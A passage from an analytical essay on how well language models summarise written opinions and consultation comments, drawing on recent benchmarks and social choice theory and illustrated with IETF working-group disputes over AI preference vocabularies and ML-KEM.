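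The researchers needed an automatic judge to score summaries against the opinions that went into them. General-purpose models did this badly. When they were given the same question, opinion and summaries as a human rater, their scores never correlated above 0.4 with the human scores on any scale. So the researchers trained a small model, DeliberationJudge, on 3,600 of the human judgments. Its overall correlation with the remaining judgments was about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model in that comparison. Nobody knows how much better a judge could do, because no two people rated the same summary from the same written opinion.

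DeliberationJudge then scored 18 models, all released in 2025 except the older GPT-4o mini. GPT-5 mini came first with 0.622, and Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model, came last with 0.550. The scores run from 0 to 1, but ratings of 1 to 5 occupy only the range from 0.25 to 0.75, so these scores convert back to ratings of about 4.0 and 3.4. It seems more likely that the judge distinguishes poorly between good and mediocre summaries than that summarising opinions is so easy that a tiny model does it nearly as well as the best one. For the five models that people had also rated, the judge's ranking for representativeness had a correlation of 0.60 with the human ranking, which could easily be chance with only five models.

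Scores rose as the number of opinions in a batch grew from 10 to about 100, and then levelled off. The test in the paper's appendix, in which GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-30B summarised up to 1,000 opinions, found no consistent advantage for early or late ones, although the introduction lists order bias among the paper's findings. This result is mildly reassuring for an ISO comment table, where the entries are largely independent. It is weak evidence of how models would handle a mailing list, where a later message may answer or withdraw an earlier one and the summary has to reflect that.

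### Two ways to be in a minority

For two of the questions, on the Trump administration's tariffs and on how AI had changed people's lives, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions each and compared how well summaries represented minority opinions and the rest. They identified minority opinions in two ways. First, they asked participants whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most people in the US, and counted everyone who said yes. Second, they converted each opinion into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and selected the tenth of opinions with the fewest similar opinions around them. They made this selection separately for each side of the tariff question and for each of eight topics on AI.

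| Opinions compared with the rest | Gap on tariffs | Gap on AI | Average gap, all ten questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who thought they were in a minority | Up to 0.08 | About 0.02 | Not measured |
| Unusual texts | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.036 |

Randomly chosen groups with as many texts as the unusual group showed a gap of only 0.001 or 0.002, so group size alone does not explain the difference. On the raters' five-point scale, 0.08 is about two-thirds of a point and 0.036 is about a third.

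The participants who felt outnumbered and those who wrote unusual texts overlapped by less than 10 percent. One participant who felt outnumbered wrote that it was unclear whether tariffs would help or hurt and that more data was needed, as many others did. One of the unusual texts argued that tariffs were good because they restart conversations about race, but its author did not feel unusual. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* suggests that models leave out the first group's views because they are written hesitantly, and the second group's because few others share their reasoning.

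These would be different failures in a standards body. The hesitant writer resembles a member who suspects a problem but can't yet demonstrate it, and the unusual one resembles the lone engineer with a technical objection. But neither definition covers the smaller side in a dispute, which is the minority a chair would think of first. Because the program looked for unusual texts *within* each side, a summary could neglect everybody who opposed the tariffs without producing a gap.

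A gap is also not necessarily unfair. A short summary of 1,000 opinions has to leave out most remarks that only one person made, and justified representation would permit this. The finding matters more for objections in the IETF, where an objection can count even if only one person raises it. People would still need to confirm the finding, because DeliberationJudge produced all these scores and could have created part of the gap if it scores unusual texts inaccurately.

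### Putting a price on each statement

Average scores do not show a chair which members a summary left out. Boehmer, Kreisel and Peters (2026), in *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting*, propose an audit that does. It treats a finished summary as a slate of statements that the members bought together. Each statement costs 1, and members can pay only for statements they accept. The audit works out what budget each member must have had. Members may have money left over, but the supporters of an omitted statement may not have more than 1 left between them, because they could then have bought it. If the slate is fair, roughly equal budgets should be able to explain it.

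Suppose six members get a slate of two statements. Three accept both, and the other three accept only "do not publish", which is not on the slate. The first three split the cost of both statements, so each has spent 2/3. The other three have spent nothing and can hold at most 1 between them, or 1/3 each. The first group has had twice the influence of the second. The audit has found a real fault, because the second group makes up half the members and was entitled to one of the two places.

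If only two members had been left out, the other four would each have spent 1/2. The two could also have held 1/2 each without being able to afford their statement, so all six budgets would have been equal. That result would have been correct, because two members out of six are too few to be guaranteed a place.

Boehmer and colleagues tried the audit on 75 statements from the consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, whose comments also served to test PROSE. They treated each statement as a voter and derived its votes from the texts. To do this, they converted the statements into embeddings with an OpenAI model, measured the similarity of every pair, and set a threshold at the 80th percentile. They counted each statement as accepting itself and every other statement whose similarity to it was above the threshold, on average about 15 of the other 74. Latent semantic analysis, a method from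 1990, chose the ten statements that made up the summary, so the result doesn't show how well language models summarise.

| Topic | Share of the 75 statements | Share of the summary | Average budget, Equal Split | Average budget, Continuous Phragmén |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure and transit | 21% | 0% | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Urban planning and environment | 16% | 50% | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Education and youth | 9% | 30% | 0.29 | 0.36 |

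An equal share would be 10/75, or about 0.13. Equal Split divides the cost of each statement equally among those who accept it. Continuous Phragmén, the researchers' preferred method, gives everyone money at the same steady rate to spend gradually on statements they accept. With both methods, the lowest budgets were in the neglected topic, among people who wanted better traffic flow. Several people who had asked for better internet and cable television also had low budgets.

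A third method, which calculates the most equal budgets that could explain the slate, showed almost no problems. Every budget was at least 0.18, and all but five were at most 0.25. A secretariat could therefore get a clean audit by choosing this method.

The similarity threshold gives the auditor even more control. In the example with six members, suppose a lower threshold makes the three opponents of publication count as accepting one of the two statements on the slate, perhaps because that statement also mentions publication. All six members then share its cost at 1/6 each. The first three pay another 1/3 each for the other statement, so their budgets are 1/2 each. The opponents can each leave 1/3 unspent, so their budgets are also 1/2, and the unfairness disappears even though the slate and the members' views have not changed. Boehmer and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold and the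 embedding model are debatable choices and that some of the resulting approvals looked wrong, but they did not try other thresholds.

This may do limited harm in Bowling Green, because the question was which topics got attention. In a standards dispute, the audit could treat two opposed members as allies because they use similar words, a weakness it shares with the 3GPP study's similarity scores. But the price method does not need embeddings. Members of a thirty-person working group could mark which statements they accept, and the calculation would then use their actual votes.

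### Sorting comments on regulations

US agencies must publish proposed regulations, invite comments and consider them before issuing a final rule. According to *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026), at least seven federal agencies report using AI tools to help analyse the comments. The published tests described here applied general models, not the agencies' own systems, to past comments.

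In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,260 comments on a proposed rule about which foods shops must stock to accept food-assistance benefits. The models included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are newer than any model in DeliberationBank. For each comment, a model had to say whether the writer supported or opposed the rule and name the main argument in one or two words.

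The four models agreed with human labels of support and opposition on 150 comments between 93 and 96 percent of the time on average, and rewording the prompt made little difference. GPT-5.4 scored slightly lower than the older Mistral Medium, by about four comments. This accuracy is good for a consultation with a thousand responses, but in a working group with thirty members it would still put one or two people on the wrong side, as Wouters's list did with Bellebaum.

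The models agreed much less about the arguments. GPT-5.4 and Gemini sorted the comments into about 235 themes on average, Llama into 162 and Mistral into 137. On a scale where 1 means identical lists of themes, lists from two prompts to the same model scored 0.13 on average, and lists from two different models scored 0.03. Some of the disagreement is only in wording, since "cost" and "expense" count as different themes. But an official who reads a list of themes with comment counts would get a different picture of the debate from each model, and an accuracy test on support and opposition would not reveal the difference.

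When Najera and colleagues gave the models 17 categories drawn up by nutrition experts, the deepest disagreements disappeared. They argue that this hides the problem without solving it, because a comment that makes three arguments still has to go into one category. In a further test, a person labelled each of 40 comments and could then revise the label after seeing the models' labels. The revisions often added an argument that appeared in none of the four models' labels.

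### Positions that turn on one clause

A member who writes "we can accept clause 7 if the test also covers low temperatures" neither supports nor opposes the draft. Najera and colleagues' models had only those two options, so they could not have reported this position correctly. The high accuracy on public comments therefore applies to standards work only for members who clearly support or oppose a draft.

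Fan and Yao (2026) ran the test closest to the standards case in *Who Gets Heeded?*, a study of comments to the US Environmental Protection Agency. They broke each proposed rule into single obligations, such as a deadline or a reporting duty. A language model then decided which obligations a comment addressed and whether the commenter supported or opposed them. Fan and Yao labelled 100 cases themselves without seeing the model's answers. Agreement, measured with Cohen's kappa (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.82 on whether a comment addressed an obligation and about 0.70 on the commenter's stance.

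A current model can usually find the clause a comment is about, but is somewhat less reliable at identifying what the commenter thinks of it. Stance is probably harder because a commenter may attack a rule as a whole while defending one exemption in it, and the model has to keep the two apart. A secretary with 300 comments to sort by clause can still save a great deal of work by using a model, provided that someone checks the stance on each contested clause.

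Fan and Yao used text similarity to decide whether the agency had changed the substance of an obligation or only its wording. When they checked the results by hand, they found that the method could not reliably tell the two apart. Changing "within 30 days" to "within 90 days" alters the obligation but only one number in the text, and a complete rewrite may leave the obligation unchanged.

Fan and Yao also found that about 57 percent of the agency's comments existed only as attachments, and that many of these came from organisations. A tool that reads only the text box would miss more than half of the comments, and most of what it did read would come from individuals. In the IETF, the equivalent would be an objection whose substance is in a linked paper or a review on GitHub.

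An IETF chair most needs to find the reply to each objection, and there is also some evidence on whether models can do this. Spangher and colleagues built a system that links comments to the agency's published responses. They tested it on the 2017 proceeding in which the Federal Communications Commission repealed its net neutrality rules, because the commission had taken the unusual step of citing individual comments in its answers. The system found 88 percent of about 1,200 known links. However, a small model in the system that narrows down the candidate pairs performed very poorly for six agencies that offered few examples to check it against, and a single working group would also offer few. A link also shows only that the agency addressed a comment, and none of these tests examined whether the reply met the objection, which is a technical judgment.

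The way researchers judge summaries is the part of these tests that carries over least to standards bodies. In DeliberationBank, raters need only recognise their own opinions, which any adult can do on topics like tipping or tariffs. A summary that changes "must" to "should" could satisfy many such raters and still be useless to someone implementing the standard. Standards bodies do have one advantage, which is that their members are few, known by name and reachable, so a chair can ask the people who wrote the messages whether a summary is accurate.

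### Speaking for people who are absent

A standards committee with no trade union member, for example, might ask a model what a union would say. Spangher and colleagues tested this idea on 558 proposed US regulations. They asked five models, from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5, how each proposal should change, and compared the answers with 43,371 distinct claims that commenters had made about the same proposals.

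Only 18 to 30 percent of the models' claims matched one made by a real commenter. Most of the rest addressed a topic that commenters had raised but made a point that none of them had made. By contrast, 65 to 80 percent of the stylistic features in the models' comments also appeared in real ones, so a reader could easily mistake an invented comment for a genuine one.

The researchers then asked the models to write as seven kinds of commenter, including an industry representative, an advocacy group and a labour union. This raised the share of matching claims by at most 2.2 percentage points. The models covered more of the human claims, with GPT-5 rising from 38 to 60 percent, but mainly because they wrote several times as many claims. When a GPT model wrote as a union, it took a different side but still argued about procedure and cost, while real unions wrote largely about safety. The model's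 agreement with real unions changed by a few points at most.

The models also opposed proposals less often than people did. Only 5 percent of GPT-5 mini's claims opposed a proposal, compared with 30 percent of human claims, and 86 percent recommended modifying it, compared with 44 percent. A committee that used such a model in place of an absent group would expect requests for amendments when the group might want the project stopped.

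Giving GPT-5 facts and citations from comments on other regulations raised the share of matching claims from 18 to 25 percent, and helped more than giving it a role. Spangher and colleagues conclude that the models lack information about these groups, not instructions. The benchmark measures only how closely claims resemble those commenters made, so a claim that no commenter made may still be a good one. A committee could reasonably use a model to draw up questions for an absent group, as long as nobody records the model's guesses as the group's position.

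Newer models have not solved this problem, at least when they play ordinary citizens. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-6-sol and Claude Haiku 5.5, with extended reasoning switched off. The researchers gave GPT-6-sol the profiles of 640 invented Koreans and compared its answers to eight policy questions with national surveys. Its results for demographic groups were off by 29 percentage points on average. In 110 comparisons where the surveys showed one group favouring a policy more than another, the model got the direction right in 49 and wrong in 51, with ten ties. None of the six models got the direction right in most comparisons.

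### What simulated discussion does to positions

Some researchers have invented participants argue, to see where a discussion would lead. Jang and colleagues compared such discussions with a real one. In 2017, South Korea assembled a panel of citizens to decide whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among panellists who took a side, support for resuming was 57.0 percent at the start, 59.3 percent after studying the materials and 59.2 percent after three days of discussion.

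The researchers built 498 simulated panellists for each model from the survey records of real respondents. Initial support ranged from 29 to 89 percent across models. After three rounds of discussion, a majority of each of the six models' panellists favoured halting construction, the opposite of what the real panel recommended. The models could state the real outcome when asked directly, but this didn't help them simulate the panellists.

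In the transcripts, participants gave reasons and responded to each other, as they would in good deliberation. In a separate set of discussions on the survey questions, the researchers reran the debates so that no participant could see what the others had written. The final balance of opinion was nearly the same for five of the six models, so most of the apparent persuasion had not come from the other participants. Restating a participant's starting position in one line before the debate sharply reduced the number who changed sides, which suggests that the shifts depended a lot on how the prompt was written. A chair could learn very little from such an exercise about whether an objector would accept a compromise.

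Discussion among models also loses facts. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, split the background to a moral dilemma or a news story into single facts and marked as critical those that could change the answer to a yes-or-no question. They gave each of several agents part of the background and had the agents discuss the question for three rounds. After each round, they counted how many of the critical facts still appeared in at least one agent's message. The table gives the results for news stories when every agent could read all the others' messages.

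| Model | Critical facts left after round 1 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 66% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 | 85% | 65% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 92% | 72% |

When GPT-4.1 agents passed messages along a chain or up a tree instead, they lost 72 percent or slightly more. The agents also agreed with one another far more than people do in online discussions of contested issues.

Gemini 3 lost 35 percent of the critical facts in three rounds, and Qwen 3.5 lost 28 percent. The earlier messages still contained what the later ones left out, and people don't repeat every fact in every message either. Human checkers also agreed only moderately on which facts were critical. The losses are still a concern for anyone who has several agents read parts of a thread and settle on a joint summary. The summary may keep each agent's conclusion but leave out the evidence for it, as happened to Bernstein's evidence in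 Wouters's evaluation.

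## Where does the assumption of fixed, well-defined preferences fail for written positions?

A researcher checks whether a summary is accurate by comparing it with what the person thinks, which assumes that the person has a definite view. Social choice theory usually also assumes that everyone knows the options in advance, and that each member can rank all of them, keeps the same ranking while the group decides, and reports it sincerely. It usually assumes, too, that each member is one person or at least behaves like one.

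A single email to a standards committee can violate all of these assumptions: "Our committee could probably live with clause 7, depending on what happens to clause 9, but we would prefer to see it deleted." Clause 9 has no final text yet, so nobody knows exactly what the options are. The writer has not compared most of the possible versions and may change position when the next draft appears. The request for deletion may be a bargaining move, and the members of "our committee" disagree among themselves. Theorists have ways to handle most of these problems, but these methods often need details that a short summary leaves out.

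### Silence, indifference and incomparability

A member who has not ranked draft A against draft B may not have stated a view (silence) or may think the drafts equally good (indifference). The member may also be unable to rank them even after careful comparison, because A is more secure and B is far easier to deploy (incomparability). Only incomparability is an incomplete preference, but a summary could easily describe the member as "neutral" in all three cases.

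In 1962, the economist Robert Aumann questioned completeness, the assumption that people can always rank any two options or call them equal. He showed that without it, under fairly mild conditions, we can still score the options so that whatever a person prefers scores higher, but a higher score no longer proves a preference. If a model rates a member's enthusiasm at 7 for A and 6 for B, the member may still not prefer A. Later economists used several scales at once and counted A as preferred only if it does at least as well as B on every scale and better on at least one. If A scores higher on security and B scores higher on ease of deployment, neither counts as preferred.

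Philosophers use a small improvement to tell indifference from incomparability. Suppose a member can't choose between drafts A and B, and correcting a confusing diagram in A produces A+, which the member prefers to A. If A and B were equally good, the member should also prefer A+ to B, so a member who still can't choose between A+ and B was not indifferent. A chair can run this test in one message, but the improvement has to be large enough to notice, and the test does not distinguish incomparability from uncertainty. A member who is waiting for performance figures may give the same answers as one who knows all the facts and is torn, but a measurement would help only the first.

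The AIPREF group ran into this problem in its draft vocabulary for websites. A website could allow a use, disallow it, or leave it out, and the draft described the last case as stating "no preference". Chris Needham of the BBC objected in *Re: WG Last Call* in September 2025 that readers could take this to mean the publisher doesn't mind. He asked for "unknown" instead. Keller and Thomson's December 2025 draft still contained the phrase, but their April 2026 version replaced it.

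A summariser needs the same correction. It should record that a silent member "stated no position", because "neutral" is a guess. AIPREF's three values still can't represent a publisher who has thought about a use and is torn. The difference between silent and torn hardly matters for a web crawler, which has to act either way, but a chair would ask a silent member for their position and might revise the draft for a torn one.

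### Winners when the rankings have gaps

Missing comparisons do not always prevent a conclusion. Suppose nine members discuss three drafts, and a draft wins if it beats each of the others by majority. Seven members have ranked all three drafts; three rank them A > B > C, one A > C > B, two C > A > B, and one C > B > A. The other two have written only that B is better than A. The table shows the result if both rank C first, both second, or both third.

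| Where the two members put C | A against B | A against C | B against C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above both | A wins 6–3 | C wins 5–4 | C wins 6–3 | C wins |
| Between B and A | A wins 6–3 | C wins 5–4 | B wins 5–4 | A cycle |
| Below both | A wins 6–3 | A wins 6–3 | B wins 5–4 | A wins |

In 2005, Kathrin Konczak and Jérôme Lang introduced the terms *possible winner*, for an option that wins under at least one way of filling the gaps, and *necessary winner*, for one that wins under all of them. Here A and C are possible winners, B is not, and there is no necessary winner. A summary can therefore state that B cannot win, whatever the two members think of C. The chair can also use the analysis to decide what to ask them. If at least one of them prefers A to C, A wins. If both prefer C to A, C wins unless both also rank B above C.

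For voting rules that award points by rank, finding the possible winners can become very hard for a computer as the number of options grows, but a group choosing among three drafts can check every case by hand.

Filling gaps makes sense when a member has a ranking but has not stated it. If the two members are torn between A and C, they have no ranking of those options to infer. A still beats B, because that result does not depend on them. But A now leads C by four to three, with two members unable to choose, and somebody has to decide whether four out of nine is enough. Further questioning cannot settle this, because it is a choice about the rule.

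### Acceptance with a condition

A member who writes "publish it if you add a warning" has compared publishing with the warning, publishing without it and not publishing. Suppose nine members hold these rankings.

| Members | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Publish unchanged | Publish with a warning | Do not publish |
| 2 | Publish with a warning | Do not publish | Publish unchanged |
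| 3 | Do not publish | Publish with a warning | Publish unchanged |

A summariser with only two columns, "for" and "against", has to put the two conditional members in one of them. Counting them in favour gives six to three for publication, and counting them against gives five to four against it. John Mattsson's conditional support caused the same kind of reversal in the TLS group's second last call. The first count is correct for publishing with a warning, and the second is correct for publishing unchanged. The version with the warning also beats the unchanged one by five to four, so it wins against both alternatives, but a two-column summary doesn't show it as an option.

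The simplest fix is to list every version as a separate option, but ten independent yes-or-no changes produce 1,024 versions. Computer scientists avoid this list by using *conditional preference networks*, which Craig Boutilier and colleagues developed around 2000. For each clause, a network records which wording a member prefers and which other clauses that preference depends on. For example, "We can accept clause 7 if the test also covers low temperatures" becomes "accept clause 7 if the test covers low temperatures, otherwise reject it".

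The second half of that entry is an inference, because the member wrote "if", not "only if", and has not said what happens if the test stays the same. Mattsson avoided this doubt by writing "if and only if", but few people do. A model that reads every "if" as "only if" will record objections that nobody made, and one that drops the condition will record an objector as a supporter. The networks also leave out the relative importance of clauses, so they may not show which of two imperfect drafts a member would accept.

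Some members' support depends on conditions outside the text. Peter Campbell's support in the TLS group depended on whether the formal-analysis reviewers had looked at the draft, which no rewording could change. A proposal in the IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) would let publishers opt into generative features only if AI developers guaranteed attribution and links. A standard could define such a preference, but the group's drafts make clear that they do not ensure anyone follows preferences. The vocabulary therefore cannot provide the guarantee that such a publisher's consent depends on, and summarising the publisher's position as "would accept with attribution" understates the gap between what the publisher requires and what the standard can provide.

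### One verdict for opposite reasons

In 2025, members of the AIPREF group complained that two categories were too broad, but for different reasons. The proposed AI Use category covered feeding a web page to an AI model that had already been trained. Open Future, the organisation of the vocabulary's co-editor Paul Keller, reported in *IEFT AI preferences working group* (2025) that critics feared publishers could use this category to restrict almost any AI tool that processes a page, including tools for people with disabilities. Needham objected that the Search category would let search engines keep using publishers' pages for AI-generated answers.

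The critics of AI Use wanted publishers to have less control and Needham wanted them to have more, but a model that sorts comments by theme could put both positions under "categories too broad". An editor reading that heading would not know whether to change the draft to give publishers more control or less.

Members who support a proposal for different reasons can also disagree once it is edited. The minutes of the IETF's *AIPREF Working Group Interim Meeting* (2025) record two arguments for an overarching category that covers all automated processing. Suresh Krishnan, one of the chairs, thought it would help because a site could refuse everything and then allow only the uses it understood. Keller wanted the category to match the EU's legal definition of "text and data mining", to help copyright holders there. A catch-all category with a different definition would still have met Krishnan's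 aim, but not Keller's.

In the TLS dispute the reverse happened, and people who shared a reason disagreed about what to do. In February 2026 Robert Relyea, writing from a Red Hat address, agreed with the opponents of standalone ML-KEM that a hybrid is better and should be preferred. He still supported publication, because some of his customers would want the standalone version despite his company's advice. He expected software libraries to implement it but leave it off by default, whether or not the IETF published the draft. He took publication to mean only "If you must do this, this is how". Watson Ladd replied, in *Re: WG Last Call*, that registering a code point, the number that identifies the method in a TLS connection, was enough for that purpose.

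Relyea would appear on the opponents' side in a ranking of the two methods but against them in a list of verdicts. Neither format would show that he and the opponents disagree about whether publishing a specification endorses it. Judgment aggregation does better because it can record "hybrids are better" and "publication is an endorsement" as separate propositions, though this can lead to the discursive dilemma.

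Franz Dietrich and Christian List proposed another repair in 2013. In their model, a person's preference between options depends on which of the options' properties matter to that person. This allows predictions that a ranking does not. If the registry notes that the IETF makes no recommendation on standalone ML-KEM, an opponent who fears only an endorsement has some reason to reconsider, but one who thinks nobody should deploy the method has none. The accuracy of these predictions depends on how well the record captures members' reasons.

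### How the AIPREF options changed

So far the options have stayed put while members' positions caused the difficulties. In AIPREF, the options changed every few months.

| Date | Categories in the vocabulary |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Automated Processing, which contained AI Training (including Generative AI Training), AI Use and Search |
| September 2025, last call | The same, without AI Use |
| October 2025, proposal after the Zürich meeting | Foundation Model Production, AI Output and Search, with an overarching category undecided |
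| December 2025 | Foundation Model Production and Search |
| April and August 2026 | AI Model Training and Search |
| September 2026 | AI Training, AI Use and Search |

At a design meeting in London in July 2025, the chairs thought there was a reasonable level of consensus. Open Future had a similar impression, but described the two sides on AI Use as irreconcilable. The editors kept the AI Use category in the draft. On 8 August the chairs told them to remove it because they found it difficult to see a path to consensus "in the foreseeable future", but said the group could still discuss it. A summary that recorded "AI Use rejected" would have misreported a postponement as a decision.

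The last call on the remaining categories failed in September. According to the chairs' account in the IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025), the most influential objection was that AI is a technique, not a purpose. On this view, asking whether somebody may use AI on a page is a bit like asking whether they may use Python. Publishers care about the result, such as a summary that replaces a visit to their site.

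The earlier categories depended on whether a developer fed a page into training or into a finished system. At Zürich, participants from AI developers that also run search engines argued for categories based on what users see. Open Future's *Evolution of the AI preference vocabulary during the Zürich interim meeting* describes how a small design team combined the two approaches. "AI Output" covered using a page to generate anything that a system presents to its clients. "Search" covered results that link to the page and quote it only verbatim.

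The new categories also had gaps. The design team disagreed about whether output that goes to another program rather than a person should count. In November, while the chairs were seeking views on the proposal, the IETF's slides still listed the meaning of "output" as an open question, so a publisher who supported AI Output and one who opposed it may have had different categories in mind. The editors had removed AI Output by December.

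Since April, the 2026 drafts have carried a warning that their contents "DO NOT REFLECT CONSENSUS of the Working Group either in whole or part", and that the presence or absence of a passage does not indicate consensus either. A model therefore cannot safely treat a group's latest draft as evidence of what the group thinks. Polls taken in meetings are not much safer evidence. The IETF's April minutes record a poll of the room that showed a strong preference for defining training to cover AI models in general, but the draft published later that month covered only models that can generate content. The minutes also need some caution because they probably began as an automatic transcript, as they render "lederhosen", the group's placeholder name for traditional search, as "laterhosen".

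### Why an old ranking cannot be carried over

The September draft of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) again uses the names AI Use and Search, as the July 2025 draft did, but defines them differently. A model comparing the two drafts could wrongly conclude that the group had returned to its earlier position.

A publisher might have stated its position in July 2025 as "no to AI Training, yes to Search". AI Training then meant training any machine learning model, including the models that search engines use to rank pages. At Zürich, a search provider confirmed that ordinary search needs such training, so the publisher's "yes" to Search would not have been enough to keep its pages in the results. Under the September 2026 draft, permission for Search includes training models that serve only the search application, and this permission overrides a refusal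 of AI Training. The same position would now permit training that it used to forbid, although the publisher has not changed its mind or its wording.

The definition of AI Use also changed. In 2025 it covered any page that went into a trained model. It now applies only to generative models and excludes pages that the user provides directly. It therefore no longer covers many of the accessibility tools that worried the 2025 critics. But the group has not decided whether pasting a link counts as providing a page directly, so even a critic who has read the new text may not know whether to drop the objection.

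A member's old ranking only partly determines their new one when options are added. If a fourth option joins three that the member has already ranked, it could go in any of four places. If two options are added, 20 complete rankings are consistent with the old one. The old comparisons are still useful, because a draft that loses to another by majority still cannot beat every rival after more drafts are added. But that holds only if the old options stay unchanged, and none of the AIPREF categories kept its wording from July 2025 to September 2026.

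Members' reasons are easier to apply to a revised text than their preferences are. Needham's message paired most of its objections with the changes he wanted, so a summariser can check each of them against the later text.

| What Needham wanted in September 2025 | The September 2026 draft |
|---|---|
| AI-related scope, with Automated Processing revised or removed | Automated Processing is gone, though the abstract still refers to "automated processing systems" |
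| A category for systems that look up pages to answer a question | AI Use, with the new definition |
| A Search category that does not let generative answers through | Search excludes summaries, but the 2025 text did too, and he found that inadequate |
| "Unknown" in place of "no preference" | Adopted |
| No list of examples of when someone might ignore a preference | No list |

This comparison would be far more useful to a chair than "Needham opposed the draft in 2025". It still does not justify writing that he supports the 2026 draft, because only he can say whether he has new objections or thinks the Search category is as bad as before.

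A further option arrived in late October 2026. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) reports that Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI all announced plans to support a separate opt-out from AI training, which Anthropic's Kevin Kelley had proposed. Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* builds the opt-out from the existing format of robots.txt, the file that lists what crawlers may fetch from a website. Nobody who stated a position before then had compared AIPREF's drafts with this proposal. The announcements could also change opinions of the drafts, because a vocabulary is more useful to a publisher if the largest developers act on it, and perhaps less useful if they have settled on something else.

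### Positions that form in discussion

A member may also have no position until somebody asks for one. In experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971, people chose between a bet with a high chance of a small prize and one with a low chance of a large prize. Many chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Psychologists later concluded that people often construct a preference when they answer, and that the form of the question affects the result. If so, even a careful and honest engineer may give inconsistent answers to "Is this draft ready?" and "Which of these drafts do you prefer?"

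AIPREF's failed last call could be an example. In their slides for the IETF's *AI Preferences Zürich* (2025), the chairs wrote that the group had appeared to converge after its spring meeting in Brussels, and that the strength of the disagreements had not been apparent then. The last call may have led people to form new objections or to voice ones they had kept quiet about. A simpler explanation, also in the slides, is that many new participants had joined since Brussels. A summary that compared the group's positions at the two dates without naming who held them could report that "the group changed its mind" when much of the group was new.

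Social choice theorists have studied discussion less than voting, as List (2017) observes of formal political theory in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*. The best-known exception, *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2012), examines whether discussion makes majority cycles less likely. It uses data from Deliberative Polls, which survey a sample of the public before and after they study and discuss an issue. The researchers looked for single-peakedness, Duncan Black's pattern in which everyone's preferences fit a single line.

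A group's closeness to this pattern is the largest share of members whose rankings all fit the same line. With three drafts, a ranking fits a line unless it puts the middle draft last. In the majority cycle with rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, each draft comes last once, so two-thirds of the members fit whichever draft goes in the middle. That is the lowest share possible with three drafts. If discussion persuades the third member to keep C first but rank B above A, everybody fits the line from A through B to C, and B beats both other drafts by majority.

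List and colleagues found that groups moved closer to single-peakedness, and not merely because people agreed more about the issue itself. The increase was larger on low-salience issues and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. This is encouraging for routine technical questions, but less so for the disputes that most need a good summary, which are highly salient to the people in them. Poll participants are also a sample of the public who are given briefing materials, whereas many members of a standards body arrive with products to protect.

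Members have to agree on which line to order the proposals along before their rankings can fit it. The AIPREF group spent much of 2025 arguing about this. Participants could arrange categories by technique, by purpose or by what users see, and a publisher and a search company might order the same proposals differently on each. The Zürich discussion shifted the group from one arrangement towards another but did not produce a stable set of options.

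Discussion can also change members' positions for bad reasons. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues use as their ideal the attitude a person would hold with unlimited information and reflection. They contrast it with claims that small groups just make members more alike, push them towards an extreme or let some members dominate. A summariser cannot observe that ideal attitude. If a member wrote "too risky" in March and "acceptable" in June, an accurate summary would give both statements, their dates and any reason the member gave for the change. If it gave only "acceptable", readers would be left to assume that an argument had persuaded the member, when the cause may have been fatigue, as it was for Rich Salz in the TLS group.

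### Opening bids and deliberate vagueness

A member can also have a clear preference and choose not to state it. A national body that needs only an extra low-temperature test might ask the committee to delete clause 7, expecting to settle for the test. Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem shows that voting rules can reward false rankings, but members writing prose have more ways to misrepresent their positions, such as being vague.

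Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 why a chair may not believe a precise report from a member with a stake in the outcome. Suppose a flaw's seriousness is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and only the member knows the value. The chair wants to spend effort equal to the seriousness, while the member wants 0.1 more. If the chair believed exact figures, the member would add 0.1, so the chair has no reason to believe them.

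A member can still inform the chair with two words, "minor" for a flaw below 0.3 and "serious" for anything above. The chair responds to "minor" with an effort of 0.15 and to "serious" with 0.65, the averages of the two ranges. A member who knows the seriousness is exactly 0.3 wants an effort of 0.4, which is equally far from both responses, so that member gains nothing by switching words. But "serious" then covers 70 percent of flaws. If the member wanted at least 0.25 more effort than the chair, the chair could learn nothing from the member's choice of words.

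Real chairs can ask for evidence, which helps a great deal, but the model still explains why a summariser should not sharpen vague wording. If a member with a product at stake writes that a problem is "serious" and the summariser changes this to "prevents deployment", the summary adds information the member may have left out on purpose.

Groups use vagueness too. In April 2026, AIPREF participants argued over whether a website's terms of use should prevail over the preferences it expresses in the vocabulary. One proposal was for the draft to declare that the terms prevail as a matter of law. Others objected that the law differs between countries and that the IETF has no mandate to rank legal instruments. Krishnan and Keller pointed to the draft's existing wording, "without prejudice to applicable laws", as neutral, and the September version keeps it. People with opposed views of the law can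 all accept that phrase because it leaves the question open. A summary saying that members agreed on how preferences relate to the law would be false, even if they all accepted the wording.

The placeholder name "lederhosen" was meant to prevent this kind of agreement. At Zürich, some participants wanted to call the category "search" to make the vocabulary easy to use. Others thought that label would create a false sense of certainty, because people mean very different things by it. The silly name let the group discuss a definition without each person assuming their own. A model that replaced it with "search" for readability would have removed that benefit.

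### Members that are themselves groups

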